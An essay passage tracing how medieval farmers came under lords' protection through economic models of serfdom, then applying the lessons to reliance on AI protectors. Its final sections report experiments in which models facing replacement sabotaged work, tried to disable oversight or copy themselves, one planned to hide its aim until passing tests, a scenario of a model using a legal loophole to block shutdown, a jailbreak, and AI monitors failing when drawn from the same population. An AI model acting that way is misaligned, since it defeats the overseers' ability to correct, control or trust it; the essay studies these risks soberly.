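APNP (2019), a Pyrenean association, describes a war between Aspe and the neighbouring valley of Lavedan that ended with a treaty in 1099. The men of Lavedan had started the war and did not want peace, because they would have to pay for the damage. Their bishop could not persuade them, so he called in the bishop of Comminges, who had a reputation for holiness, and got him the title of papal envoy to give him more authority.

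Valleys also made agreements across what became the frontier between France and Spain. The French Ministry of Culture's *Fiche type d'inventaire du patrimoine culturel immatériel de la France* describes a ceremony involving heifers that commemorates a peace of 1375 between the valleys of Barétous and Roncal. In 1609 Aspe swore "eternal peace" with Ansó, on the Aragonese side. APNP explains that earlier treaties had set up a tribunal for disputes between shepherds, though the valleys still sometimes seized each other's animals and took hostages.

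A lord who wanted to raise dues in such a valley faced a community that was used to acting together and could defend its passes. But these treaties concern relations between valleys, so they do not show how much a poor household in Aspe owed its lord, or whether its richer neighbours treated it any better than a lord would have.

### Did any one safeguard suffice?

The comparison below uses four safeguards that might have stopped protected people from becoming bound to their lords. Several entries are rough, especially those for Castile and the valleys.

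| | Rival lords | Ownership of land | Outside court | Capacity to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English free farmers, 1066 | Many, even within a village | Yes, and most could sell | Hundred and shire courts | In the king's army |
| English villeins, about 1200 | None they could freely turn to | No, they held from the lord | Closed to them against their lord | Little |
| Castilian behetrías, 1352 | Several, often from one family | Holdings subject to dues | The king, who held an inquiry | Little evidence |
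| Byzantine villagers, tenth century | Patronage banned | Yes, with limits on sale | The emperor's officials | In the emperor's army |
| Aspe and nearby valleys | One lord, kept at a distance | Shared pastures | Tribunals set up by treaty | Strong, and under their own control |

The right to change lords helped people most when lords competed for them and the lord they left had to stop collecting dues. In England, rival lords helped farmers as long as each lord wanted followers and could defend them, but a conqueror removed the rivals within twenty years. In Castile the rivals stayed, but many belonged to the same family and several could take dues from one village.

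Land ownership also failed as a safeguard. The English free men of 1066 owned land, as did the Frankish farmers of 811 and the Byzantine peasants who sold theirs for bread. An owner without food reserves may have to sell in a bad year, and one without a court to enforce his rights can lose his land to a stronger neighbour. But owning land made the other safeguards more useful. An English farmer who brought his land with him had much more to offer a new lord than a man who brought only his labour.

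The people of the valleys could protect themselves by fighting because they were organised and the mountains favoured them. The sworn league of 859 also had weapons and courage, but Frankish magnates easily destroyed it. English and Byzantine farmers who fought did so under a ruler's command, which made them of some value to him but gave them little power of their own.

The evidence is strongest for access to an outside court, because of Chesterton and manors like it. But a court could limit a lord's demands only when the ruler behind it wanted them limited, and farmers had very little influence over that. Henry II's judges used the same procedure to protect free tenants and shut out villeins. Byzantine emperors protected small farmers while they needed taxes and soldiers from them, and even then enforced the law unevenly. In thirteenth-century Catalonia, strong government helped tie peasants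 to the land.

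## Economic models of protection paid for with labour

Economists have tried to explain serfdom with simplified models in which lords and peasants each make the best choice open to them. With such a model, economists can work out what would follow from a few stated conditions, such as plentiful land or a peasant's ability to move, though not how a particular family became unfree. Historians can then compare the result with the historical record.

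### Serfdom as a contract

*The Rise and Fall of the Manorial System* (North and Thomas, 1971) treats western European serfdom as an exchange of the serf's labour for the lord's protection and justice. The model begins in the tenth century, with plenty of unused land, few people and no effective central government. Peasants who could not fight needed someone with weapons and military skill to protect them.

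A lord who kept raiders away from one family also kept them away from its neighbours, so every family had a reason to let the others support him. Economists call this kind of protection a public good. Somebody had to compel families to contribute, and the lord had the force to do it. That force also made him the obvious person to settle disputes.

In this model, competition from other lords stopped a lord from taking everything. Lords wanted more peasants because land was worth little without people to work it and because, up to a point, sheltering more families in a castle lowered the cost per family. A serf had no right to leave, but he could slip away to another manor or, later, to a town, and a rival lord was unlikely to send him back. North and Thomas accept that lords sometimes agreed not to compete, but they think such agreements tended to break down because any lord could gain by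 attracting more peasants. The custom of the manor also limited a lord's power to change the terms. North and Thomas argue that in eastern Europe strong states stopped lords from competing for labour, and that serfs there ended up close to slavery.

North and Thomas also try to explain why serfs paid mainly in labour. If a serf owed a fixed amount of produce, the two sides had to agree on which goods, of what quality, and what would replace the barley if it failed. With hardly any markets, they had no going prices to refer to. If the serf worked on the lord's land instead, each side could grow what it wanted. The lord then had to supervise people who had little reason to work hard, since he could not dismiss them, but North and Thomas think this was less trouble than the bargaining. As markets spread in the twelfth century, many lords took money instead. Prices in England roughly tripled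 early in the thirteenth century, which made fixed money payments worth much less, and lords went back to demanding labour.

### How voluntary was it?

Fenoaltea (1975), in *The Rise and Fall of A Theoretical Model*, argued against treating serfdom as wholly voluntary and free of exploitation. He also thought that North and Thomas had considered too few kinds of agreement, all of them forms of direct barter, and that labour dues were not the most efficient even among those. If he is right, the use of labour dues does not show that lords and serfs had settled on the most efficient terms, and lords may have demanded labour simply because they had the power to do so.

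Serfdom also fits poorly with North and Thomas's definition of a contract as a mutual agreement that neither side can change alone. Castle lords in Catalonia and the sheriff's men at Bergholt in Suffolk raised dues without the peasants' consent, so on this definition those peasants had no contract. North and Thomas describe the serf as "born to a contract", which is hard to reconcile with mutual agreement, and they concede that the lord often dominated the court where a serf would have to sue him.

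Their account of competition has better support, including the Frankish kings' ban at Meersen on taking in other lords' men. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, lords in the later medieval West rarely, if ever, captured the whole surplus from the land their peasants worked. The limit could have come from custom or resistance as well as from rival lords.

In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner attacked the idea that population explained serfdom. If a shortage of workers freed serfs in the west after the Black Death, the plague that reached western Europe in 1347, then falling population should have freed them in eastern Europe too. Instead, forced labour increased there as population fell, in what historians call the second serfdom. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), Brenner rejected every claim that the balance between land and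 labour affected serfdom. He thought the outcome depended on whether lords had the power to hold peasants by force. North and Thomas had allowed for the eastern exception but admitted that they had no theory of why eastern states became so different from England.

### Why scarce labour tempts lords

North and Thomas thought that scarce labour helped peasants, but Domar (1969) explained why it might hurt them. He published his working paper, *The Causes of Slavery*, the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*.

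Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. If good land is free for anyone to farm, a landowner must pay a hired man at least what he could earn on his own farm, which is everything he produces, so nothing is left for the landowner. A government that wants a class of landowners who do not work could give them all the land, but while peasants can move, the landowners will bid against each other until wages take up nearly the whole product. If the government also abolishes the right to move, the bidding stops, and a landowner can keep most of what a peasant produces above what the peasant needs to live.

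He took the idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for about 50 of the years between 1492 and 1595. It could not support its army from taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected them to live off peasant labour. Meanwhile it conquered better soil along the Volga, and peasants left the centre of the country to farm it. The greatest landowners could attract the remaining peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The soldiers kept losing tenants and wanted to end free movement. Peasants had been free before 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later, after Ivan the Terrible and a long civil war had weakened the great landowners who competed for them.

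Domar acknowledged that free land was not enough to produce serfdom, since it had produced family farms in the American North. Nor was it necessary, because serfdom could outlast free land or begin without it. The outcome depended on what the government did, which his model did not explain. Conning, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, later built a formal version that also accounts for farming methods and initial land ownership. Ownership matters because empty land is no refuge for a peasant if a lord already has the right to it.

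The historical evidence for Domar's model is mixed. Domar thought the late Roman Empire supported it, because the population fell and emperors tied farmers to the land. But the emperors who made the laws on coloni were mainly worried about tax, so a shortage of labour may have been a secondary reason. Catalonia is harder to reconcile with the model, because peasants there were freest while new land was available, and lords increased their demands when land ran short.

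Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help with the hardest case, the Black Death. The plague made labour scarce in England, but serfdom did not revive. He suggested that landowners could not unite behind a ban on movement because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract other people's, while those who had lost few wanted to keep theirs. North and Thomas give a similar account from the peasants' side. Lords tried to make the survivors take over empty holdings on the old terms, but peasants left for other lords who were eager to have them. To keep their tenants, lords had to lower rents and offer leases for life.

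### Where a worker could go instead

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarce labour can have either effect. An employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stands for every means of coercion, from armed guards to a friendly court. He then offers a worker terms, with a wage if the work succeeds and perhaps a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets whatever he could earn elsewhere, which economists call his outside option, minus the harm the employer can do him on the way out. He accepts when

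expected wage − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ *u* − *g*

where *u* is the outside option and *g* is the level of coercion. Each extra unit of *g* lets the employer offer the worker one unit less. For a serf, *g* would be part of the cost of leaving, meaning everything he would lose by quitting his lord.

When workers become scarce, output falls and its price rises. An employer then gains more from each worker's effort, so he spends more on coercion, which is Domar's effect. But scarcity also raises what workers can earn elsewhere, and in the model this surprisingly leads the employer to use less force. A worker with better options is expensive to push hard, so the employer settles for less effort. The work then succeeds less often, so he pays the wage less often and saves less by forcing it down.

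A shortage of workers increases coercion only if it raises the value of what they produce by more than it improves their alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to answer Brenner. They suggest that western peasants had much better alternatives after the Black Death. In eastern Europe, towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted the region's farm produce, so the value of a peasant's work probably rose by more than his alternatives improved. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure either change.

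Other employers affect the outside option as well. A runaway may escape to a town or end up with another lord who uses force. If the two are equally likely, each one-unit rise in employers' average coercion lowers every worker's outside option by one unit. If four runaways in five end up with such a lord, the same rise lowers it by four units. A castle lord who treated his own peasants harshly therefore also made running away less attractive to his neighbours' peasants.

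Each employer in this model starts out matched with a worker and only has to prevent him from leaving, so employers do not compete to attract workers. The model fits the case of Gandelbert, the prisoner of Marmoutier, much better than that of the English farmers of 1066 who picked their own lords.

Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, applied the framework to 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Scholars had largely dismissed Domar's idea before this study, according to *Advantage* (2018), a University of Warwick magazine. The Bohemian evidence supported it, since villages with more land per worker suffered more coercion on balance. The effect was much larger when the researchers also counted animal labour, and it weakened as land became more plentiful relative to labour. Because they studied a single serf society, differences between political systems could not distort the comparison.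 It also means that their result shows the effect of scarce labour only where lords already had legal power over peasants, and does not explain why England's lords lost that power.

### What a farmer would pay

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how a lord could charge more without protecting anyone better. Let L be what a farmer would lose in a year without the lord's protection, and C his cost of leaving, spread over the years so that the two are comparable. The highest yearly fee he will bear is

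F = L + C

If the lord asks for more than F, the farmer does better to leave and take his chances.

| | L | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raiders would cost him 40, and he can leave freely | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Leaving would also cost him land and standing worth 25 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| The lord harasses people who leave, which adds 15 to the loss | 55 | 25 | 80 |

The highest fee the farmer will accept has doubled from 40 to 80, although the raiders are no more dangerous and the lord is no better at stopping them. The increase comes from the cost of leaving and from harm that the lord himself would do. Harassment also works on a farmer who has not yet accepted a lord, raising the highest fee he would accept from 40 to 55 with C still at zero. The poor men of 811 had accused officials of this kind of pressure.

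F is the most a farmer would pay, and one who bargained well might pay much less. A rival lord can lower this maximum. If another lord offers the same protection for 10, the farmer will pay his present lord at most 10 + C, where C is the cost of changing lords. That limit is 10 if he can move freely and 35 if moving costs him 25. The Castilian behetrías kept C low by letting villagers replace their lord.

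### When a lord keeps his promise

Even a modest fee is worth agreeing to only if the lord sticks to it. Suppose he has promised to take 20 a year. He could instead seize 100 at once, in animals, tools and stored grain, after which the tenant would leave and pay him nothing more. Let *d* be the value he puts today on one unit of next year's income. If he keeps his promise, his income is worth

20 + 20*d* + 20*d*² + … = 20 ÷ (1 − *d*)

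This equals 100 when *d* is 0.8. A lord who values next year's income at 0.8 or more of this year's does at least as well by keeping his promise. At 0.9, keeping it is worth 200 to him, so he does. At 0.7, keeping it is worth about 67, so he takes the 100.

If the tenant cannot leave, this restraint disappears. The lord can seize 100 this year and go back to collecting 20 the next, which is better for him than taking 20 every year, however patient he is. The same is true if a new tenant will immediately take over the farm on the old terms. Scarce labour therefore makes a lord's promise more reliable as long as tenants can leave, because he cannot easily replace the one he robs. Custom, fear of revolt or the risk of leaving the tenant too poor to farm might still restrain a lord whose tenants cannot leave.

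The calculation also suggests that an abbey, which expected to last for ever, should have kept its promises better than an officer with a short posting. But Skaperdas, in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, finds that giving more weight to the future can intensify conflict when people are willing to take what they want by force. A lord who expects to hold land for decades may treat his tenants better but also be more willing to fight his neighbours for more tenants.

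### Organising before hiring a protector

The farmer in the illustration faces his lord alone, and his only threat is to leave. Barzel (2001), in *Collective Action and Collective Decisions*, a chapter of *A Theory of the State*, argues that people need a way to act together to protect themselves from their own protectors. Without it, the strongest person in a group can subdue the others one at a time. He can then make revolt harder, so people who wait until he abuses his power may be too late to stop him. Barzel therefore expects people to organise before making a deal with the protector.

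With the same numbers, suppose ten tenants agree that all of them will leave if the lord robs any one. If he seizes 100 from one tenant and collects 20 from each of the other nine, he gets 280 this year and nothing afterwards. Keeping his word brings him 200 every year, which is the better choice if he values next year's income at least 0.29 times as much as this year's, so robbing a single tenant is unattractive to all but the most impatient lord. But he could still rob all ten at once for 1,000, and the minimum value at which he would keep his word is then 0.8, as before. The agreement therefore stops him from robbing tenants one at a time, but they need the strength to resist him to stop him from robbing everyone.

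In a review for the Independent Institute, Georg Vanberg objects that Barzel assumes people manage to organise but never explains how. He contrasts the book with the economist Mancur Olson's view that states began when a bandit settled down among people he had been robbing and kept other bandits away. Olson did not expect the victims to be able to constrain such a ruler in advance. Vanberg also points out that if Barzel were right, early states would mostly have been under their subjects' control and dictatorships would have come later, whereas history looks more like the reverse.

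Vanberg's criticism is convincing about how states began, but it does not address Barzel's reasons for organising early. Medieval farmers would have had trouble doing this, because a man usually commended himself alone or with his family, when he needed help. Organising could also be dangerous, as it was for the members of the sworn league of 859.

### Protectors who fight each other

Konrad and Skaperdas (2010), in *The market for protection and the origin of the state*, ask what happens when providers of protection compete by force. They begin with peasants and bandits but no lord. Each peasant divides his time between farming and guarding his crop. In their simplest case, the share of the crop he keeps equals the share of his time he spends on guard, so he does best to split his time evenly. He grows half of what he could have grown and keeps half of that, or a quarter of his potential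 crop. Half of the population live as bandits.

A single ruler then arrives, hires guards and ends the banditry. If peasants can resist him as well as they resisted the bandits, they still end up with a quarter of what they could have grown, and the ruler keeps the gain from better security. If he is harder to resist, they do worse. In one example, a peasant who spends half his time guarding his crop can keep only a quarter of it from the ruler. The peasant does best by spending two-thirds of his time on guard, which leaves him with 4/27 of what he could have grown, or about 15 per cent, less than he had when bandits were robbing him.

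Competition among lords does not help the peasant in this model, because he cannot move. A lord gains peasants by taking territory from other lords, so each hires warriors, who grow nothing. As long as lords earn more than peasants, more people become lords. Eventually fighting and the upkeep of armed men use up nearly everything that better protection had added, so total output is only slightly higher than under the bandits.

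North and Thomas expected competition to limit what lords could take. Konrad and Skaperdas reach the opposite result because they assume that peasants are tied to the land, a condition they think was far more common in history. Both can be correct, but for different places. A lord could win followers by offering better terms where farmers could choose their lord, as in eastern England before 1066. Elsewhere he had to take followers from somebody else, and the peasants bore much of the cost.

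Peasants in the model are best off when they govern and guard themselves, since no lord takes a profit. But each member of a community of 20 gets only a twentieth of the benefit of the time he spends guarding it, so people contribute too little, and the problem grows with the size of the group. Self-governing communities therefore stay small. With lords all around, a small community must put so much into fighting that its members end up with less than a lord's peasants. Konrad and Skaperdas showed this only for particular formulas and do not rule out exceptions. The model does not account for mountains, so the valley of Aspe and its neighbours may have been an exception.

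## What the history suggests about relying on an AI protector

Farmers who sought a lord's protection often faced a danger they could not handle alone. Artificial intelligence (AI) could put many more people in that position. Powerful AI systems, or the people who control them, might hack, defraud, manipulate or attack others faster than anyone could respond. People might then rely on another AI to guard their money, legal rights and physical safety.

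Part of this danger already exists. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but judged too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Few people could defend a computer against such a system without help from another AI.

### Who has proposed or feared AI protectors

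The feudal comparison is older than today's AI. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2012) applied it to Apple, Google, Amazon and other technology companies in *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism*. Computer users had once installed their own antivirus software and looked after their own files. By 2012 they left this to companies whose security they could not inspect, and trusted those companies to treat them well. Schneier called the arrangement feudal security. He thought most individuals and small firms gained from it because the companies were better at security. But a company could cut off a customer arbitrarily or make it hard to take data elsewhere.

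Schneier admitted that he was romanticising medieval history. In his 2013 update, *More on Feudal Security*, he claimed that peasants became serfs once lords realised they had all the power, and that the centralised state and the rule of law later provided the stability feudalism lacked. But in the Middle Ages, strong government helped tie Catalan peasants to the land, and Henry II's courts left English villeins under their lords' jurisdiction.

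More recent writers put AI in the protector's role. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for AI agents that work for their users instead of for online platforms. Mark Nottingham, in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, describes user agents, programs such as web browsers that act for the person using them, as a form of collective bargaining. A browser protects all its users from website owners who could otherwise demand to run whatever they liked on each person's computer.

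Others fear such protectors. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a well-meaning AI as guardian of all humanity, like the guardian a court appoints for someone who cannot manage his own affairs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to have little choice but to rely on automated defence, because an army without it would lose.

None of these works is about commendation. Except where a writer is named, the parallels below between medieval agreements and AI are inferences from the earlier history. They can help readers decide what to ask about an AI protector, but not predict how one would behave. Here, an AI's "aims" are the results it reliably acts to bring about, whether or not it has anything like a human wish.

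### Giving up the means of self-defence

Farmers who commended themselves seldom had much military strength to give up. They lost other ways of protecting themselves, such as the land that fed them, the right to leave, or their standing as witnesses in a public court. These losses mattered little while the lord behaved well, but they made him much harder to resist if he did not.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control to AI through a series of sensible decisions. A firm first lets AI write its emails, then run its projects, then supervise whole departments, and its competitors have to do the same to keep up. Soon the work is so fast and complicated that only more AI can manage it, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. Krook expects the same in private life. Once an AI's choices are reliably better than a person's own, anyone who overrules it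 can expect a worse result. Each decision to defer is then reasonable, but the person gradually loses the ability to decide alone.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian governments need people to staff the police and the army. Those people can refuse orders, and the rest of the population can revolt as a last resort. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have much less to fear from either. The people of Aspe could make treaties and hold their valley because they did their own fighting, and a population that had handed all its fighting to machines would lack that strength.

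Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks this loss would matter even if the protector never took advantage of it. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another when he *can* interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. On this view, people who lived safely under a benevolent AI would be unfree, like a kind owner's pet, because their safety depended on its goodwill. Sparrow accepts that governments also have great power over citizens, but citizens can challenge a government's actions and ultimately overthrow it. He doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

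People have good reasons to accept some dependence. Most cannot defend their own computers well, and if hostile AI systems are already too fast for them, they gain nothing by refusing a protector. The medieval cases raise the narrower question of whether people keep anything they could use against the protector. An English farmer of 1066 relied on his lord, but many such farmers could still sell their land and turn to a public court.

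### A protector who can raise the danger

Some lords offered relief from dangers they themselves controlled, as poor men said Charlemagne's officials did in 811. A protector could also increase the danger without threatening anyone. When late Roman patrons got taxes cut for their own villages, unprotected villages had to pay more. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar pressure with AI: each firm or army that relies on AI makes it riskier for the others not to.

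*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to explain how people can accept a deal that harms them. The weaker side compares an offer with what will happen if it refuses, which may be much worse than its situation before the stronger side appeared. Both sides can therefore agree peacefully to a deal that leaves the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. In Mohseni's model, an AI with very strong bargaining power gives people no more than they would get by refusing, or what it must provide to keep them useful, whichever is greater.

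An AI protector or its owner might be able to exaggerate dangers instead of creating them, because people who rely on the AI to detect threats may have no other way to check its warnings. A farmer, by contrast, could see who had sent him to war. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests models for related behaviour. In one scenario, a model that influences what content people see finds that it could subtly increase their trust in AI and reduce their support for regulating it. The paper counts leaving public opinion alone as the correct answer.

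Checking a protector is harder when its owner keeps secrets. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, says that an AI system can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. He complains that companies keep their choices secret and tell the public to trust them.

A company that sells protection isn't necessarily behaving like the officials of 811. Locksmiths, for example, profit from burglary without causing it. Vikings and bandits were real, and so are criminals with AI tools. But a farmer who suspected his count could at least complain to the emperor's envoys when they were in the district. People who suspected an AI protector would need someone who could investigate it without relying on its own account of the danger.

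### The cost of leaving

The man in the Tours document could never leave his lord, but many English farmers in 1066 could move to another lord and take their land with them. Much of the risk in relying on an AI protector would depend on whether its customers could likewise leave and keep their property.

Schneier compared technology customers to serfs because they found it so hard to move their data from one company to another. An AI that looked after someone's health, money and legal affairs would hold more than an email company does, including passwords, medical records and perhaps years of knowledge about that person's habits and enemies. A new AI might protect the person badly until it had learned as much, and the switch itself could leave him exposed. As in the earlier fee calculation, the protector could demand more without protecting anyone better if leaving were harder. It might demand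 personal data or obedience instead of money.

Unlike land, data can be copied and carried anywhere, which helps people who want to leave a protector. A reader commenting on *More on Feudal Security* objected that no internet company had a monopoly and said a five-second search had turned up ten alternatives to Facebook. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* argues for open standards that let different systems work together, public access to computing power and independent AI models, and rules against platforms shutting out competitors. If these measures worked, people could change AI protectors far more easily than most farmers could change lords.

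People might still be unable to do without AI, just as an English farmer could choose among lords but seldom go without one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. They argue that once wages, supplies and infrastructure depend on AI, switching it off would deprive people of their livelihoods.

This is a forecast, and dependence does not always lead to subjection. People depend heavily on electricity without becoming subject to the power companies, partly because governments regulate those companies and partly because a power station has no aims. Dependence on AI would be more dangerous if the system had aims of its own, or if governments could not regulate its owners.

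### Terms for people not yet born

A dependent farmer's children had less to bargain with than he did, and courts treated his service as evidence of their status. Modern courts would be very unlikely to bind a child to an AI because a parent had relied on it. But children could still inherit a parent's dependence, even with no legal duty.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might begin before AI can do a job well. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. Children would grow up without skills that their parents had reasonably decided not to pass on. They might also live under laws that AI systems had helped write and that nobody could understand without AI.

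The same paper gives a political reason why later generations could be worse off. It argues that governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, that need helped turn autocracies into democracies after two generations. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its citizens might be in the same position as people in an oil state, however generous the payments they received. They would depend on the government economically and would no longer have economic power over it.

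People who foresaw this might try to fix the terms in advance. Mohseni explains that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, and that a safeguard people negotiate later will reflect its greater power. He therefore expects commitments to work best if people make them while they can still halt the development of more capable and independent AI. Even then, the commitment has to hold against a system that may be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

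Medieval laws that protected people who had entered service by choice, such as those of Aistulf and Ervig, were hard to use without witnesses or money. Such rights tend to weaken with each generation, because the people who need them have fewer witnesses and less money. An AI's records might help, since they can outlast the witnesses, but only if someone other than the protector can read them.

### Rivals, allies and monitors

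In eastern England before 1066, farmers benefited from having several lords to choose from. Thompson (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. In one version of the model, an AI is too strong for any government to punish and gives no weight to human welfare, but it wants the goods people make. People cannot resist it, but they can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory.

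Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can seize goods worth 100 this year or take 60 every year. If it seizes everything, people leave, and it collects only 20 a year from then on. Taking 60 is at least as good for the AI if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. People lose a great deal in either case, but the threat to leave makes a patient AI take less. Thompson notes that people lose this protection if the AIs collude or if one becomes much stronger than the rest. William the Conqueror ended English farmers' choice of lords by becoming much stronger than the other lords.

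Mohseni is less hopeful about competition, even if the AIs don't collude. Rival AIs may bid for people's cooperation, but none will offer more than that cooperation adds to its output. If people add very little, having several bidders hardly helps them. And when several similar groups can supply the same thing, the AI can get them to undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without an agreement.

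Rival protectors can fight each other as well as bid for clients. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to deter one another from seizing an overwhelming lead in AI by threatening sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They consider this potentially stable, like nuclear deterrence. But they also recommend building AI facilities far from population centres, presumably because people nearby could suffer if deterrence failed. Konrad and Skaperdas found much the same danger in their model of lords, in which peasants who could not move paid for their protectors' wars.

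People might also use some AI systems to police others. In another part of Mohseni's model, well-behaved AI systems leave a share of resources to people, while misaligned ones (those whose aims conflict with what people want) keep everything and so tend to multiply faster. Suppose well-behaved systems leave a tenth, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 40 per cent of what those hold. The expected penalty is then 20 per cent, more than a misaligned system gains by keeping the extra tenth, so misaligned systems die out.

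The result changes if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, because the number of honest monitors falls as misaligned systems spread. With these numbers, the misaligned systems still die out if they start as less than half of the population, but they take over if they start as more than half. For similar reasons, Mohseni rejects the suggestion that one well-aligned AI would be enough to keep people safe.

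### A protector that does not need people

Lords needed people to plough their fields, but an advanced AI might need no human labour at all. This is the most important difference between lords and AI systems, and it weakens every parallel so far. A lord's power over people was worth little if they died or ran away, so he had a reason to bind them and sometimes, when labour was scarce, to offer them more. An AI that needed no human labour would have little reason to turn people into anything like serfs, but people would lose the bargaining power that even serfs had.

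The greater danger might therefore be neglect. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States. Most of them disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, which didn't require anyone to hate them. The closest historical parallel may be Victor of Vita's story of starving people whom nobody would take even into servitude.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how neglect could harm people in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output grew. Businesses might stop maintaining supply chains that only people used.

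Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for much longer than many people expect, even if AI becomes better at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she gains by paying Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do it. By the same principle, which economists call comparative advantage, an AI might leave some tasks to people because its time is worth more elsewhere.

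Mohseni replies that people must contribute enough to live well, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that they will. In his model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that does not care about them will leave them that much only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. If the AI no longer needed people at all, an ability to do damage could replace usefulness, but they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. As AI became more productive, the same damage would be a smaller share of its output and would protect people less.

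This does not prove that an independent AI would harm anyone. The writer Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to hurt them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. They could lose out if the AI can always use more land or energy to pursue its aims. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to limit the harm it causes, such as pollution. But this would be hard to do if the AI needed nothing from people.

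AI might instead remain a tool that people control. The protector would then be a company or a government, which is closer to a medieval lord. But its leaders would need far fewer workers and soldiers than lords did, so the people they protected could be in a weaker position than serfs were.

### Shaping a protector's aims

A commended farmer had to accept his lord's character as it was. Kings could threaten a bad lord and priests could preach to him, but nobody had designed his character. Developers have much more influence over an AI's character, because they train the AI before anyone relies on it. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of making an AI's aims match what people want.

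Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* offers dogs as a hopeful precedent. Most breeds are friendly because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. By the same argument, AI systems need not become selfish as long as people choose which ones survive. The precedent applies only while the breeders stay in charge. Mohseni notes that in such a relationship with a much stronger AI, people could end up as the domesticated animal.

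Evidence from 2026 shows that training can change a model's behaviour, but not that developers can guarantee the result. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that what a model reads about AI during training can be self-fulfilling, making the model better or worse aligned. Developers could use this to improve a model, but text that nobody chose for the purpose could also make it worse. In one of the study's test scenarios, a model with legal protections discovers a loophole that would let it acquire property and contracts, making it extremely hard for people to modify it or shut it down. An AI protector with legal rights might well have to choose whether to use such a loophole.

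Salib and Goldstein, also writing in 2026, review earlier experiments with less comforting results. Researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that other systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models then introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In another study, a version of Claude that researchers had deliberately misaligned planned to hide its aim until it had passed every test. The experiments show that good behaviour under testing does not always prove good aims, but the situations were artificial, so they do not show how often models would misbehave in these ways in ordinary use.

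An AI protector could also fail because someone manipulated it. According to the title of Schneier's 2026 article, users jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5 within days, getting it to ignore its safety rules. A lord's enemies could bribe or defeat him, but they usually could not talk him out of his duties with a cleverly worded message.

How well aligned an AI must be depends partly on its power. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives a weight between 0 and 1 to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. Once it no longer needs people, the weight that keeps them as well off as before is at least

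*kx* ÷ (*kx* + *b*)

where *k* is the AI's capability, *x* is the share of resources people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. If people need a tenth of all resources, the minimum is about 0.14 when capability is 1 and 0.94 when it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units he chose, but for an AI that can always use more resources, the required weight rises towards 1 as capability grows. An AI whose goal could be satisfied with limited resources would not need to be nearly so well aligned.

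Sparrow argues that an AI's good aims would not be enough to make people free, because they would still be at its mercy. He considers an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to harm people, which might meet his objection, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Fixed aims would also be risky, because the AI's idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

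### A protector that may not die

Unlike a lay lord, a church never died, so it could keep its claims on a family indefinitely. An AI could also outlast its customers, since people can back it up and copy it.

Thompson thinks an AI that expects to exist for a very long time would treat people better. Even an AI with no rivals, whose subjects cannot leave, would lose future income if it took so much that they stopped producing. A long-lived AI should care more about that income, so he expects it to tax people instead of taking everything. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it gives little weight to the future.

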